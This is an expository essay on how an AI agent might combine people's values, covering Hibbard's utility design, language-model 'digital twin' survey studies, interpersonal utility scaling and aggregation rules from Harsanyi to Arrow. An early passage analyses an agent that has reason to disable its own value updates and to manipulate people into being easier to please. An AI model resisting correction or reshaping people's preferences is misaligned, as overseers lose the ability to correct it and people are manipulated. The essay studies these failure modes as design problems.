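A system that acts on a person's original values can also change that person for the worse. Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Hibbard's agent would stop encouraging him at its next update, but it would already have changed his life by then.

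Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, this rules out every action.

Regular updates also conflict with the agent's current goal. Suppose it expects that in ten years people will want to turn the reserve into farms. Under today's scoring, that change would lower the score from 0.85 to 0.6, so the agent has a reason to disable the update. To address this problem, Hibbard proposes a "self-modelling" agent, which uses its past records to predict the score that its whole procedure, including the updates, will give to each action. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score. Because the predictions already allow for changing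 values, the agent has less reason to resist an update.

This agent would again gain by making people easier to please, so Hibbard adds a filter that compares how people rate the same stretch of history before an action and on several dates after it. If the ratings rise, the action may have changed the people, and the agent counts the action's value as 0.

- A filter that forbids any rise blocks the action.
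- A filter that forbids a rise on average allows it, since the changes add up to −0.1.
- A filter that weights the three dates by 1, 2 and 3 blocks it, since the weighted sum is +0.1.

Hibbard leaves the choice among these filters to the designers, but none of them distinguishes manipulation from help. Treating people for depression may lead them to rate the same events more highly, and the chosen filter would then block the treatment, while it would allow an action that made everybody bitter. Hibbard hopes that better education will change people's values, yet the filter could block a school that provided it. He has no proof that the agent's goal will stay as its designers intended, and suggests that they estimate and reduce the probability of failure.

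### The worst off and the dead

An average can favour a future in which most people do well and a few do very badly. Hibbard therefore considers a rule based on John Rawls's theory of justice, under which the agent maximises the lowest score anyone gives. He rejects it partly because no society helps only its least contented member. The rule also fails if one person is inconsolable, because the lowest score then stays the same whatever the agent does for everyone else.

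The minimum rule also has no good way to handle death. Suppose Ana gives a score of 0.8, Ben gives 0.7, and Cleo, who is ill and unhappy, gives 0.1.

| Cleo's score after her death | Lowest score after her death | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing the agent does can raise the minimum |
| Her last score, 0.1 | 0.1 | Nothing the agent does can raise the minimum |
| None, because she leaves the list | 0.7 | The agent gains from her death |

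In a large population somebody dies every day, so an agent that counted the dead as 0 would soon have no reason to prefer one future to another. Hibbard settles on a compromise between the average and the minimum:

$$U(x,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_d g\big(v_d(x,f)\big)$$

The function $g$ rises more and more slowly, so the agent gains more by raising a low score than by raising a high score by the same amount. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list with a score of 0, so Cleo's death lowers the total, and the agent still has reasons to help Ana and Ben. After her death, her score is 0 for every future, so it doesn't affect later choices. If she wanted her orchard preserved, her wish counts only if living people care about it.

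### Who is on the list

The designers list everyone alive when the second agent starts, so that the agent can't gain by adding people. If Ana's and Ben's scores average 0.6, for example, creating eight contented people who each give a score of 1 would raise the average to 0.92. But a permanent list would leave out everyone born later. Hibbard suggests that the existing members decide by consensus, at each step, who counts as human, which would let them admit newborns and new kinds of beings. A single member could keep anyone out if consensus means unanimity, and a majority that despises some group could exclude it if a majority is enough.

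Simulated parents or guardians answer for people who cannot judge for themselves, such as young children. This gives parents extra influence. Suppose Ana has four children and scores each future for them as she does for herself, while Ben has none. Farms then average (5 × 1 + 0.2)/6 = 0.87 and the reserve averages (5 × 0.7 + 1)/6 = 0.75, so the agent builds farms. Without the children, it would have chosen the reserve. Animals are not on the list, so their interests count only through the people who care about them.

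### Surveillance, consent and majorities

The first agent has to observe people very closely to predict how they would judge any future. Hibbard calls his design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He still prefers it to private AI systems, whose competition with each other might endanger people. He suggests a contract in which people agree to be modelled in return for having their values counted.

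Hibbard describes two ways to opt out. People can refuse to talk with a surrogate, but the first agent still observes them and includes their values, perhaps less accurately. They can also refuse to be observed and modelled, except for what the agent picks up incidentally when it watches others. They then have no direct influence on its choices, and only other people's compassion protects them.

A majority can also outvote the people it harms. Suppose flooding a village would raise the scores of 900 people from 0.6 to 0.7 and lower the scores of its 100 inhabitants from 0.9 to 0.1. The gains add up to 90 and the losses to 80, so an agent that maximises the average floods the village. If $g$ is the square root, the gains shrink to about 56 and the losses to about 63, so the agent doesn't flood it. But it would if 1,100 people gained that much instead of 900. Hibbard acknowledges that how much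 protection people get depends on $g$. He trusts people's collective judgement more than fixed rules, but notes that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery long persisted in another.

In the 2012 paper, Hibbard argues that the agent will never cause human extinction as a side effect, because every sane person would give extinction a score close to 0. This does not follow if the agent can take risks. Suppose the present course has an average score of 0.6, and a project has an 80 per cent chance of leading to a future that scores 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction. The project's expected score is about 0.72, so the agent goes ahead. People would accept this gamble if their scores were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. But they rate only single futures, and someone who rates these two futures 0.6 and 0.9 may still refuse a 20 per cent risk of extinction.

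### How well language models answer for real people

Hibbard's first agent would learn its model from a detailed record of everyone's life. The closest existing systems are language models that answer survey questions as a particular person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gave a model two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults. A later revision of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's answers from before 2023 to predict their later answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave models people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested the models on 19 new studies.

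| Study | Measure | Nothing about the person | Demographics only | Detailed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Same answer | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Jia and colleagues (GPT-5.4) | Same answer | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness of answer | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

The percentages in the last row look high because a near miss earns most of the credit for an exact answer, and random answers would score 62.9 per cent. In the first row, the figure for "nothing about the person" comes from guessing the most common answer every time. When Park and colleagues asked the participants again two weeks later, the participants repeated their answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The detailed data therefore took the model about two thirds of the way from the "nothing about the person" figure to 79.5 per cent.

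These results may differ partly because the studies asked different kinds of questions. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested new material, and detailed data hardly improved accuracy on it. An agent's possible futures would often be even less familiar.

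Hibbard's formula treats everyone alike, so swapping Ana's and Ben's scores for a future would change nothing. Predicting individuals correctly therefore matters less than getting the average and spread of scores right for each future. Current models get both the average and the spread partly wrong. Peng and colleagues found that the average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by 0.35 standard deviations, and estimated that the simulated average was about as accurate as the average from ten real people. Hibbard expects averaging over many people to filter out noise, but averaging cannot remove an error that most of the simulated people share.

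The simulated answers in Park and colleagues' best prompted simulation had 87 per cent of the spread of the real ones. If all scores shrank towards an average of 0.6 in that proportion, a person whose true score was 0.1 would get a score of about 0.17. The agent would then underestimate how badly off the worst-off people are, and the function $g$ would protect them less than its designers intended. Jia and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest for people with unusual patterns of answers, so small minorities may be the hardest to represent.

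Simulated people can also differ from real ones in what they object to. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested a scenario in which about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. Only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of the simulated people refused, depending on the model. Judges like these might approve a dam that real people would reject. Zhang and Ma also found that telling a model the date and recent events barely improved its predictions, so keeping the values up to date would require new answers from real people.

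The results for groups are more encouraging. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a score of 84.3 per cent for predicting the direction of differences between groups, with half credit for predicting no difference. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes models trained on volunteers' choices between policy proposals. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of people gave a better estimate of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone.

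Designers could ask real people about some futures and use their answers to correct the simulated scores. Zhang and Ma corrected personality scores this way and removed most of the error in the averages. Correcting the scores is harder when an agent searches for the best future, because it tends to pick futures whose scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 futures are all really worth 0.6, and the simulated averages have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest average will typically be about 0.76, and the agent will choose that future but get only 0.6.

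## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Hibbard's agent averages people's scores between 0 and 1, which assumes that a tenth of a point means as much from one person as from another. Any method that adds up people's utilities needs some assumption about how their scales compare.

### What rescaling changes

Ana's utilities for farms, a reserve and a reservoir are 1, 0.7 and 0, and Ben's are 0.2, 1 and 0. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, even between lotteries, but it makes an agent that maximises the sum of their utilities choose farms instead of the reserve.

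| Total | Farms | Reserve | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana + Ben | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 10 × Ana + Ben | 10.2 | 8 | 0 |

Both rows describe the same two people. Whether farms or the reserve has the highest total depends on the units chosen for each person's utilities. The reservoir can't have the highest total because both people rank it last.

Adding a constant to one person's utilities doesn't change how the futures rank by total utility, since every total rises by the same amount. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) separates comparisons of gains from comparisons of levels, and a sum requires only comparisons of gains. A rule that helps the worst off requires comparisons of levels, as Harsanyi points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). With the original numbers, this rule picks the reserve, which has the higher minimum (0.7 against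 0.2). If Ben's utilities all go up by 5, Ana becomes the worst-off person in every future and the same rule picks farms.

### The case against comparing people

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Observers who disagree about which of two things A prefers can ask A or watch what A chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking A and B does not help, and a blood test does not measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined someone who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste. He thought people could call this claim hateful but could not refute it. He accepted that governments may treat everyone's capacity for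 satisfaction as equal, for convenience or on ethical grounds, and objected only to calling this science.

Better instruments would not be enough to compare people's utilities. Suppose brain scans show the same response in Ana and Ben. Perhaps they feel the same, or perhaps Ana feels ten times as much and her brain shows a tenth as much activity per unit of feeling. List concludes that the evidence does not settle such comparisons but that they are still possible. He compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that rival translations can fit everything a foreign speaker says and does, yet people translate successfully by relying on conventions. For utility, one convention is to treat the same outward signs as the same utility. Another is to choose two morally important states, such as deprivation and having enough, and treat the difference in utility between them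 as equal for everyone.

Harsanyi defended the convention about outward signs as ordinary scientific method, because assuming a difference that leaves no observable trace is unwarranted. An agent like AIXI would also favor the convention, since one conversion rate for everybody takes fewer bits to describe than a separate rate for each person. But letting the agent average over the alternatives would be dangerous. Suppose the hypothesis that Ana feels $10^{100}$ times as much as Ben takes 40 extra bits. Its relative weight is about one in a trillion, but it still adds about $10^{88}$ to the expected size of her utilities. Larger numbers with short descriptions make the average infinite, for the same reason that unbounded utility functions fail. The designers therefore have to fix the ratio between people's units, or at least limit it.

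### Comparing by judgement or by felt intensity

Harsanyi proposes that an observer can estimate another person's utility with

$$U_i(A_i)=V(A_i,R_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the person's situation, including the resources available to them, and $R_i$ lists the psychological characteristics that explain why their tastes differ from other people's. The function $V$ represents the psychological laws that connect the two. Since $R_i$ contains all the differences between people, $V$ is the same for everyone and its values can be compared across people.

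Nobody knows $V$, so observers use their own estimates, which Harsanyi expects to be least accurate for people whose backgrounds are very different from the observer's. He replies to Robbins that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He also concedes that when a group claims to get great enjoyment from an esoteric kind of abstract art that the observer does not enjoy, the observer may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it or deceive themselves. Harsanyi thinks few public decisions depend on such cases, but the decision about the valley might, since Dora regards the river as an ancestor. Ana and Ben would probably estimate the strength of Dora's feeling differently, and the designers would have to choose between their estimates.

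In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024), Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, argues that we can compare people's utilities by how intensely they feel. Most people would agree that your preference for an ant bite over a pool of boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as my preference for no ant bite. For finer comparisons, Ng's unit is the smallest improvement a person can notice, an idea from Francis Edgeworth's 1881 work. If Ana prefers farms to the reserve by 30 noticeable steps, and Ben prefers the reserve to farms by 50, the reserve wins by 20.

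Edgeworth assumed that these steps are equal for everyone. Ng derives their equality from a weaker principle, that a change is good if at least half the people prefer it and nobody else notices enough of a loss to object. It follows that welfare stays the same when half the people each gain one unit, an amount just too small for them to notice, and the other half each lose one. If two such changes are made in a row, with the halves chosen so that everyone except two people gains once and loses once, then one of those two gains two units and the other loses two. Welfare has not changed, so their units count equally.

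The method gives more weight to people who can notice finer differences, who may not care more about the outcome. It also cannot measure Ben's wish for the river to run free after his death. Ng could accept that result because he regards happiness as the only thing valuable in itself, but an agent that adopted his scale would no longer maximise Ben's utility function.

### Equal range

Another approach uses only each person's own utility function and gives everyone the same range:

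$$\hat u_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i}$$

One method rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, and the agent maximises the sum. Multiplying all of one person's original utilities by ten then has no effect, so people can't outweigh others by reporting huge utilities, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes.

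Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that this is the only rule that meets a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation for a restricted set of preferences. They start from a planner who obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respects unanimous preferences, and add three requirements:

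- The trade-off between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- It does not change when people revise their view of an option that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the other options.
- Swapping two people's preferences makes no difference.

These requirements force equal weights on the 0–1 utilities. They also exclude policies that some people would defend, such as extra weight for a minority whose values differ sharply from everyone else's.

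Scaling everyone's utility to an equal range can reverse a conclusion based on money, another possible common unit. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, compare a firm that charges students $20 and adults $35 with one that charges everyone $30. The single price leaves buyers better off by $82,500 in total, compared with $71,250 under two prices. But on a scale where 0 is a price at which nobody buys and 1 is a price of zero, the single price lowers students from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises adults only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are the same size, two prices therefore give the higher total on this scale.

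The result depends on which outcomes set the range. Suppose 60 people share Ana's utilities and 40 share Ben's. With the reservoir included, farms total 68 and the reserve 82, so the agent chooses the reserve. If the designers delete the reservoir, which everybody ranks last, each person's range covers only the two remaining options. Farms then total 60 and the reserve 40, so the agent builds farms. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection back to Arrow in 1951.

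Scaling over only the available options also ignores how much is at stake. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from the economist David Pearce, four children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another, while a fifth child dies under the first plan and is cured under the second. With only these two plans on the scale, the extra toy counts as much for each of the four as survival does for the fifth, and the first plan wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and the second plan wins. Peitler and Schlag prove a theorem for each version, so their axioms give no basis for choosing between scaling over the available options and scaling over all possible ones.

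### Equal variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) proposes dividing each utility function by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average. The paper is mainly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but that problem has the same mathematical form as putting different people's utilities on one scale.

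Their main complaint about equal range is how it treats views that sort everything into two levels. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Equal range makes the lie as bad on the absolutist view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so it implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist view were 0.000001 per cent.

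The two methods can give different results even with only two people and four equally weighted options. Person 1 has utilities 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 for options a, b, c and d, and person 2 has 0, 1, 1 and 0. The standard deviations of their utilities are about 0.421 and 0.5.

| What the method makes equal | a | b | c | d | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | b |
| Standard deviation | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 | a |
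| Average distance from the median | 3.64 | 2.36 | 2 | 0 | a |
| Average difference between two options | 1.94 | 1.69 | 1.5 | 0 | a |

Person 2 likes half the options and dislikes the other half, which gives the largest standard deviation possible for that range of utilities. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks person 2's preferences relative to those of person 1, who mostly cares about one option.

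Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend equal variance as giving everyone an "equal say". They measure a person's influence by the distance between that person's utility function and the nearest flat one, because someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence. If each option is a dimension, person 1's utility function is about 0.84 from the nearest flat one and person 2's is 1 away. Each distance is twice the person's standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal standard deviations. But this relies on straight-line distance, which they admit is not obviously the right measure. If distance means the largest gap on any single option, the same argument supports equal range.

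Another of their arguments for equal variance comes from voting. A small increase in weight should bring the same expected benefit to whichever view receives it, measured on that view's own scale, and only equal variance achieves this. If one counts only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change matters, the argument instead supports the method in the last row of the table.

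An equal say in this sense does not guarantee that everyone gains from taking part. In the example, person 2 gets 0, the worst possible result. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) rejects equal variance as a basis for compromise because it can leave one party expecting to lose from the deal.

### When the options are all computable futures

If the scale covers every future that an agent like AIXI considers, outcomes that nobody will ever experience can set a person's range. Suppose Ben's worst computable future is one in which every river in the universe is poisoned forever, and he rates it −999 on the scale where the reserve is 1 and farms are 0.2. Dividing by his range of 1,000 shrinks his preference for the reserve over farms from 0.8 to 0.0008. If Ana's best and worst futures are still farms and the reservoir, her preference for farms stays at 0.3 and the agent builds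 farms. If Ben instead rated the poisoned universe −1, his preference would count for 0.4 and the agent would choose the reserve, but his behavior in the valley is unlikely to reveal which rating is right.

Scaling over only the currently available futures would avoid the poisoned universe, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that it leads to circular choices. With equal range and two options, each person's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the method becomes majority voting. If three people rank three plans in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, a majority prefers plan 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. An agent that rescaled at every step could also change people's influence by closing off options.

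Equal variance gives little weight to improbable extremes that are not too large, but it needs a probability for every option. In the four-option example, raising the probability of a from 25 to 40 per cent and lowering the others to 20 per cent each changes the totals to 2.11 for a and 2.25 for b. The choice switches to b although nobody's preferences have changed. For AIXI, these probabilities would depend partly on the reference computer. The universal mixture gives only the probabilities of percepts given the actions, so the designers would also have to add a distribution over the agent's own actions.

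If the agent used its current beliefs, the scales would shift as it learned and acted. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend using the agent's original prior. For AIXI, that is the mixture before the first percept, in which few histories contain anything like the valley.

### Single concerns and unlimited ones

Using the original prior gives enormous influence to people who care about one rare thing. Suppose Eli cares only about an old bridge in the valley, and the prior gives a probability of one in two million to histories in which it stands. If he rates those histories 1 and all others 0, his standard deviation is about 0.0007, and dividing by it makes the bridge worth about 1,414 to him. If Ben, whose concerns are broader, rates half of all histories 1 and half 0, his standard deviation is 0.5 and his largest possible gain after scaling is 2. On any question that affects the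 bridge, Eli can outweigh 700 people like Ben.

Eli has no say in almost every other history, but that doesn't compensate the people of the valley for his influence in this one. The agent acts in a world where the bridge exists, so they would never see those other histories. Giving everyone's utilities an equal range limits Eli's stake to 1, but that is still far larger than the stake of someone like Ben, whose range includes the poisoned universe.

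Neither method works for a person whose utility has no limit. If Ben values the river in proportion to the number of fish in it, his range is infinite, so scaling by it turns every finite difference into 0 and he has no influence. His variance under a prior like AIXI's is not finite either, by the argument that rules out unbounded utility functions.

A ceiling on Ben's utility makes both methods usable, but how his utility rises toward that ceiling then determines how much he counts. Suppose the reserve would have 10,000 fish and farms none, and Ana's preference for farms is still 0.3. If the designers use $n/(n+1)$, with $n$ in thousands of fish, the reserve is worth 0.91 more than farms to Ben, and the agent chooses the reserve. If they keep his utility proportional to the number of fish up to a ceiling of 100,000, the reserve is worth only 0.1 more to him, and the agent builds farms.

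## Combining many utility functions into one objective

After designers put everyone's utilities on one scale, they still need an aggregation rule, which combines the separate functions into a single objective. Suppose three people, A, B and C, face three possible futures, X, Y and Z.

| Future | A | B | C | Average | Lowest | Product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
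| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0.168 | 2.24 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.12 |

An agent that maximizes the average picks X, which gives C nothing. If it maximizes the minimum, it picks Z, where the worst-off person has more than in X or Y. If it maximizes the product or the sum of square roots, it picks Y. The agent could instead act only on preferences that everyone shares, but then it could not rank any of the three futures, because C's order is the reverse of A's and B's.

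### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for adding utilities comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people, with three conditions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The overall ranking, which here is the agent's, meets them too.
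- If everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the agent, and if someone also prefers it, the agent prefers it. Economists call this condition "ex ante Pareto", because it concerns prospects before chance has decided the outcome.

An agent that meets these conditions must rank lotteries by the expected value of

$$U(x)=w_1u_1(x)+w_2u_2(x)+\cdots+w_nu_n(x)$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility function and the weights $w_i$ are positive and the same for every outcome $x$.

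Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the two-person case using an example about dividing fruit. Suppose Ana and Ben both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ana assigns an apple 0.6, and Ben assigns a strawberry 0.8. On the agent's scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the agent ranks the tosses equally.
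2. Let $w$ be the agent's score for a banana to Ana and a coconut to Ben. To Ana, an apple is exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Ben gets a coconut either way, so the agent must give "apple to Ana, coconut to Ben" a score of $0.6w$. By the same reasoning, "coconut to Ana, strawberry to Ben" scores $0.8v$, where $v$ is the score for a coconut to Ana and a banana to Ben.
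3. The first toss is worth half the score of the apple and strawberry together. The second is worth half of $0.6w$ plus half of $0.8v$. Since the tosses are equally good, the apple and strawberry together score $0.6w+0.8v$, which is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

The general theorem holds even when the agent cannot hand out goods separately. The Pareto condition makes the agent's utility depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages both that list and the agent's utility, so the agent's utility must be a linear function of the list.

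The theorem does not determine the weights. In the three-future example, the weighted sum is highest for X if C's weight is less than 1.75 times each other person's, for Y if it is between 1.75 and 3 times, and for Z if it is more than 3 times. Any of the three choices is consistent with the theorem, provided the agent uses the same weights in all its other decisions. Harsanyi defended equal weights by imagining someone who chooses with an equal chance of turning out to be each person, but equal weights have no definite meaning until the designers have chosen a scale for each person's utility function.

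*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an agent which violates the Pareto condition only slightly still comes close to maximising a weighted sum of people's utility functions. The requirement that everyone hold the same beliefs about the facts is a more serious limit. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mention it in a footnote in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

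### Does the sum measure well-being?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between lotteries and may not be proportional to well-being.

For instance, suppose the numbers in the three-future table measure well-being, and each person is cautious enough that their utility is the square root of their well-being. Each person then considers a certain 0.25 just as good as an even chance of 1 or 0. Harsanyi's sum with equal weights adds the square roots and picks Y, while a utilitarian adds the well-being itself and picks X.

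Greaves replies that the word "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but not whether one improvement was twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi chose one acceptable way to make the word precise, and his critics have no better-defined quantity to offer instead. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk and show, under their assumptions, that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, responds to a third defence of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds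 it inadequate as a normative argument.

How much this matters to a designer depends on where the numbers come from. If the agent learned people's utilities from their choices between lotteries, and its task is to serve their preferences, the theorem applies whatever well-being is. Hibbard's agent, however, uses ratings of single futures. If people are cautious in the way just described, his function $g$, which rises more and more slowly, could convert their ratings into the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem requires. If the ratings already are such utilities, applying $g$ means the agent no longer maximizes their sum.

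### Alternatives to the sum

The minimum rule depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. If Z gave each person only 0.41, it would still rank above Y, even though A would lose 0.29 and B would lose 0.19 while C would gain 0.01.

Maximising the sum of a concave function of each person's utility is a compromise between maximising the average and maximising the minimum. One such function is $u^p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1. In the example, the agent picks X if $p$ is above about 0.7 and Y if it is lower. If $p$ is negative, $u^p$ falls as $u$ rises, so the agent minimises the sum instead. Below about −3.4 it picks Z, as the minimum rule does. Choosing $p$ therefore means deciding how much A and B should give up for C.

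John Nash proposed the product in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. Each factor is a person's gain over a baseline, the utility that person would get without an agreement. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same and nobody has to compare units between people. But changing the baseline can change which option wins. The table uses a baseline of 0 for everyone. If C would get 0.3 without an agreement, Y would score 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.042 and Z would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. The rule would then pick Z, and C would gain from having a better fallback.

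The unanimity rule makes no trade-offs between people, so it can compare few options. It can still reject some lotteries, such as a 20 per cent chance of X and an 80 per cent chance of Z. This lottery gives A, B and C expected utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so Y is better for A and equally good for the others. But unanimous agreement becomes rare in large groups. If each of 100 people independently has a 99 per cent chance of preferring one plan to another, the chance that all 100 prefer it is only 37 per cent. The agent also needs a default for when the rule doesn't rank the options. If the default is to keep whatever already exists, and that is X, C's utility stays at 0.

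Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's result to people and groups that cannot rank every pair of options. The group then has a set of weighted sums of utilities instead of one. An agent that uses all positive weights, and prefers one option to another only when every sum ranks it higher, closely resembles one that follows the unanimity rule. Narrowing the range of weights lets the agent rank more options. For example, if C's weight must be between 1 and 1.5 times that of the others, the agent ranks X first.

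None of these rules includes rights. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that agents which maximise reward fit utilitarian theories more easily than theories in which a person's rights override the general good. A designer could add a floor, such as a requirement that nobody gets less than 0.3, and let the agent maximise the average among the futures that meet it. The agent would then pick Y.

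### What the alternatives cost under uncertainty

All these alternatives face a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can either toss a fair coin to decide which of two people gets 1 and which gets 0, or give each of them 0.45 for certain. Both people prefer the toss, since each expects 0.5 from it. An agent that maximises the expected minimum, product or sum of square roots chooses the certain option, because the toss always leaves one person with 0. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay about combining human values in an AI, argues that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead to a choice that is worse for every member of the group. An agent like AIXI always faces this danger, because it is never certain about its environment and so every action is a lottery.

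The agent could apply its rule to people's expected utilities instead. The minimum would then be 0.5 for the toss and 0.45 for the certain option, so the agent would prefer the toss, as A and B do. But it would also prefer the toss to giving either person the 1 outright, and no expected-utility maximiser can rank a lottery above both of its outcomes. An agent that recalculated at every step would keep tossing forever, because each toss would leave the loser with an expected utility of 0 and another toss would raise the minimum back to 0.5.

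A commenter on the essay raises the same difficulty with two parties, one wanting to fill the universe with paperclips and the other with staples. Another participant suggests tossing the coin first and then building an agent that serves the winner. Each party has an expected utility of 0.5 before the toss, and the finished agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The first commenter objects that this agent would have only one party's goals, so only the toss would be fair.

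Some critics of Harsanyi instead use these cases to reject his conditions. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group can reasonably prefer a fair toss to handing the prize to one person, and so need not meet the independence condition. Others reject the Pareto condition for lotteries because they value equality in the final outcome. They can defend choosing the certain 0.45 by pointing out that the toss is sure to leave somebody with nothing.

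### When the agent knows only rankings

People often find it easier to rank options than to give them numbers, but a ranking carries less information. A and B both rank the futures in the order X, Y, Z, and C ranks them Z, Y, X. These rankings would be the same if Y gave C a utility of 0.01 instead of 0.4, so an agent that had only the rankings could not compute the product of the utilities or the sum of their square roots.

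Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rankings also create a deeper problem. Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Arrow considered rules that turn every possible combination of complete, transitive individual rankings into one complete, transitive group ranking. He showed that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher (Pareto).
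- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).

Majority voting on each pair of options meets the three conditions but does not always produce a transitive ranking. Suppose three people rank the plans for the valley as follows.

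| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Farms | Reserve | Reservoir |
| Person 2 | Reserve | Reservoir | Farms |
| Person 3 | Reservoir | Farms | Reserve |

Majorities of two to one prefer farms to the reserve, the reserve to the reservoir, and the reservoir to farms, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. These preferences are circular, like the choices that came from rescaling two options at a time. An agent that followed the majority at every step would replace the farms with a reservoir, the reservoir with a reserve, and the reserve with farms, and pay for the work each time.

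The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence. It gives an option one point each time a person ranks another option below it. In the cycle, all three plans get 3 points. If person 2 now moves farms above the reservoir, farms get 4 points and the reserve still gets 3. The group now prefers farms to the reserve, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

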